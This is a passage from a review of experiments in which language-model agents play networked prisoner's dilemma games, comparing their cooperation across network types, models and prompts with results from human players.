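Giving these agents time to search ahead made them less cooperative. With one set of payoffs on a random network, the default version cooperated 50% of the time with no search time and 39% of the time with ten seconds.

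### Language models on the Zaragoza networks

Recent studies mostly use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the two Zaragoza networks. They kept the same payoffs and the same sequence of shuffled neighbours.

Each position on the network had its own agent. The first prompt closely followed the instructions given to the pupils, including the colours that stood for cooperating and defecting. It told the agent to maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as human. In later rounds, the prompt listed the round number and the last choice and earnings of the agent and each neighbour, but nothing about earlier rounds.

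On the grid, the nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Copies of a model that others had altered to weaken its alignment training also behaved differently from the original. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its cooperation curve on the grid was closest to the pupils', so the other conditions are a more independent test of how well it matches them.

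The next table compares average cooperation and the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, which measures how much players differed from each other. The last column gives the standard deviation expected by chance if every agent chose by tossing a coin weighted to match the agents' average cooperation rate.

| | Pupils: average | Agents: average | Pupils: spread | Agents: spread | Spread from coin tosses |
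|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 | 6.5 |
| Grid, shuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Heterogeneous, shuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

On the fixed networks, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it differed by only 2.3 points between the two networks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues emphasise this similarity to people. Twenty repeated runs on each network gave similar results. The agents saw only the previous round, so their decline cannot come from the gradual learning or loss of patience that might explain the slow decline among people.

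The agents match the pupils less closely when neighbours are shuffled. Cooperation among the agents was then 12.3 points higher on the heterogeneous network than on the grid, compared with 3.0 points among the pupils. On the heterogeneous network, the agents also cooperated more with shuffled neighbours than with fixed ones, while the pupils did the reverse. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so some of this could be chance, but the data do not support calling these agents insensitive to the network.

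### How close is close?

On the fixed grid, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found an average gap of 8.3 points between the agents' and the pupils' cooperation in the same round. The gap between the overall averages was nearly as large, at 7.7 points, so the agents cooperated less than the pupils in nearly every round. The correlation between the two curves was 0.61, mostly because both fell and then flattened. For the changes from one round to the next, the correlation was only 0.28.

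The agents' individual behaviour matched the pupils' less well. On the fixed grid, the agents differed from each other hardly more than if they had all chosen at random with the same probability of cooperating. They repeated their last move 57.9% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the pupils and 58.7% expected from random choices with a 29.1% chance of cooperation. On the heterogeneous network the agents varied much more, probably because they had different numbers of neighbours.

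Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions. It ranks the pupils and the agents separately from least to most cooperative, then averages the gaps between pupils and agents of the same rank. On the fixed heterogeneous network, the agents were 9.1 points from the pupils, while simulated coin tossers with the pupils' average were 7.4 points away. With shuffled neighbours, the coin tossers were closer to the pupils on the grid and the agents were closer on the heterogeneous network. The coin tossers had the advantage of the correct average, but they are still a weak baseline for a model of human variety.

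The agents' choices did depend on their neighbours, however, often more strongly than people's did. On the fixed grid, pupils who had just cooperated did so again about 46% to 58% of the time, depending on their neighbours. The agents' cooperation rates differed from the pupils' by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 after defecting. When more neighbours cooperated, pupils who had defected were slightly less likely to return to cooperation, whereas agents who had defected were more likely to.

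### Adding random players

Some of the Zaragoza pupils may have played without any strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random, cooperating half the time.

This brought the agents' rule after cooperation closer to the pupils' on the grid, and the typical error fell from 40 to 26 points. The spread of individual cooperation also moved closer to the human one in most conditions, as expected when a fifth of the players cooperate about half the time and the rest much less. The correlation between round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47, but with 51 rounds and a single run, that increase is little more than one standard error. The average distance between the two curves grew slightly.

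Of the shares of random players the researchers tried, 60% brought the curve closest to the pupils'. The typical error was about 5 points, compared with 10 points for a population made up only of language models. Because a mostly random population matched the human curve better than the language model did, the curve is poor evidence about how anyone decides. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise warn against treating the random players as a correction that makes the model human-like.

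### GPT models on rings

Jin Han and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiments using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players. They prompted the models with the original instructions, adding only a request to emulate a human. In the first experiment, eight agents with two neighbours each played at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, on a fixed ring or with shuffled neighbours. In the second, rings of 25 agents covered all nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours. They ran each experiment five times.

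People cooperated more on the fixed ring than with shuffled neighbours, while GPT-4 did the opposite. GPT-3.5's cooperation alternately rose and fell from one round to the next. In the larger experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated around 50% of the time, whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated a lot with two neighbours and less with more, and tended to sustain cooperation when the ratio was at least as large as the number of neighbours. That is fairly close to the b/c > k rule, although Han and colleagues conclude that neither model seems to recognise the network it is on.

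Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators with both GPT models, even when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbors (b/c > k). Among people, Rand and colleagues found that the defectors' lead shrank in that case until it was no longer significant. Han and colleagues say that human cooperators earned more, which overstates the contrast with the GPT models.

Han and colleagues also tested single agents whose four neighbours followed a script. All four cooperated for five rounds, and then one, two or three of them switched to defection. Claude, a model from Anthropic, and GPT-4 cooperated at high rates at first, but almost never after three neighbours had defected. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, a model from Mistral, kept cooperation rates near or below 50%. The paper's discussion describes some of these models' responses differently, but GPT-4 reacts to its neighbours in both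 accounts, so its weakness on the fixed ring did not come from ignoring them.

This study's results cannot be compared directly with those of the Zaragoza simulations, because it used the strict prisoner's dilemma with tiny groups on rings, and its prompts told agents to behave like humans, while the Zaragoza prompts told them to maximise their earnings. The finding that GPT-4 cooperates more when its neighbours are shuffled also comes from only one combination of payoffs and number of neighbours, played by eight agents at a time.

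A similar reversal appears in games between two players, though the evidence is weak. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models with the Plön payoffs. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Llama and Phi instead cooperated more when the prompt said that partners would change, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen always cooperated. Gao and Raffo seem to have run each condition only once, and they matched an agent with an opponent that had no memory instead of shuffling a group.

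### Agents with assigned personalities

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 agents different personalities based on the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. The agents ran on a small Llama model and chose separately for each neighbour, so this was not the broadcast game. An agent's prompt described its own personality, its neighbour's personality type, their past rounds together and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

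Cooperation here means the share of ties on which both players cooperated:

| Network | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Small-world, few random ties | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% |
| Small-world, many random ties | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% |
| Heterogeneous | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Results for the same type of network varied by up to 21 points between runs, while the four networks differed by 7 to 11 points within a run. The order of the first three networks was the same each time, including in larger runs with 100 and 300 agents, so network type probably has a small effect for this model. Qiu attributes the effect to tight clusters on the regular network, which protect cooperators from distant defectors. But the regular network had a clustering coefficient of only 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the small-world network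 with few random ties, so clustering cannot explain the effect.

The choice of model mattered far more than the network. On the regular network, Google's Gemma produced 14% cooperation and Alibaba's Qwen 6%.

Qiu also assigned personalities to the five best-connected agents on the heterogeneous network. Cooperation was 67.5% when these agents were sociable and caring, 28.0% when they were commanding and strategic, and 43.8% when personalities were assigned at random. The effects were in the same direction in the other runs, although the gain from caring agents was only 6 points in one of them.

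This resembles the idea that hubs can lead a network to cooperation, but the mechanism may be different. Hubs have many ties, so changing how they play directly changes total cooperation. The other agents could also read the hubs' personality types in their prompts. When Qiu removed all personality descriptions but left the opponents' types visible, the agents still behaved according to the stereotypes. Removing the record of past rounds barely changed cooperation in two-player games, so these agents did little to return favours.

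### Agents that can change their ties

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played the broadcast game for 16 rounds with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, and could drop or add ties after each round. All-Mistral groups always cooperated, and Llama 3 groups nearly always did. Phi-3 groups cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time. Gemma 3 groups cooperated 19% of the time when they started on a small-world network and 76% when they started on a random one.

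The number of ties is a better candidate explanation than the random structure, which Fardnia and colleagues credit. In their mixed groups, the small-world network started with 6.25 neighbours per agent and the random one with 2.5. Each agent had a budget of $1.00 and paid $0.05 per neighbour each time it cooperated. An agent with six neighbours who got nothing back could cooperate for only three rounds before the rules forced it to defect. With three neighbours it could cooperate for six rounds, and with two for ten.

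The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Cooperation was 65% with neutral instructions, 89% with instructions for agents to maximise their own wealth, and 93% with instructions to maximise society's wealth.

### When strategies evolve

In the experiments above, agents decided for themselves how to respond to their neighbours. In other studies, successful strategies spread by design, as they did in the models by Nowak and May and by Santos and Pacheco. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the repeated game on several networks. Their strategies, written in English, French or Hindi, replicated and mutated over 100 generations.

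Cooperation survived in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on networks with hubs, as Santos and Pacheco would predict. It rose and fell sharply when every agent was connected to every other, or only to one central agent. Language also affected the outcome, with French strategies the most volatile and Hindi ones shifting towards defection. On most networks, cooperation was correlated with success, unlike on the human grids.

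deCurto and deZarza, in *Theory Grounded LLM Societies Coordination*, likewise built evolutionary updating into groups of up to 80 agents, and found that the network significantly changed both how much agents cooperated and how equally they shared the gains. Neither result is evidence that people should respond to networks in the same way, since people show little sign of copying success.

### Newer models

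Most of the models tested on these networks are well behind the current frontier, and nobody seems to have published grid or ring experiments with today's strongest models. The nearest evidence comes from games without a network. *CoopEval* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2, reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason before answering. It also cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

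A shuffled network is closer to a series of single games than a fixed one is. If newer models defect whenever they don't expect to play the same partner again, they may cooperate less on a shuffled network than on a fixed one, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern. On a fixed network, the outcome would depend on whether they expect their neighbours to reciprocate, which a single-round game can't test.

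New models also differ from one another in how they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several companies and generations and, as the title indicates, found that they behaved similarly in competitive games but differently in cooperative ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends earlier work to newer models from several providers. An experiment on a network would also need to include newer models from several providers.

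### Inferences about people and about AI agents

A simulation that matches the human results is weak evidence about why people behave as they do. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had already shown that rules which ignore neighbours' earnings produce the same average cooperation on different networks, so many explanations could account for that pattern in people. The simulations with mostly random players show that many explanations could also account for the decline in cooperation. Matching how individuals respond to their neighbours would be stronger evidence, but the language models did worst on that measure.

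A language model's training data may also include reports of the experiments. *CoopEval* suggests that models may do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is so common in their training data. Renaming the moves as colours makes the game harder to recognise, but the Zaragoza prompts also reused the published instructions, which may have been in that data too. Simulated players are better used to search for conditions worth testing on people, for example by running many combinations of benefit, cost and degree before recruiting anyone.

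For groups of AI agents, the most consistent result is that the model and the prompt affect cooperation more than the network does. Cooperation among Gemma, Qwen and Llama agents differed by more than 40 points on Qiu's regular network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that telling the agents their neighbours were human substantially changed their behaviour. Agents that know they are dealing with other AI systems may therefore behave differently from those in the Zaragoza simulations.

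Groups that run on a single model have a further weakness: their agents can react to the same cue in the same way and all change their behavior at once. People's differences keep a population from doing this, but on a grid, agents with the same model and instructions varied far less than people. GPT-3.5 agents may have reacted in this uniform way when their cooperation rose and fell every other round. No one has tested whether mixing models would dampen such swings on a large network, since the mixed groups so far had only eight agents.
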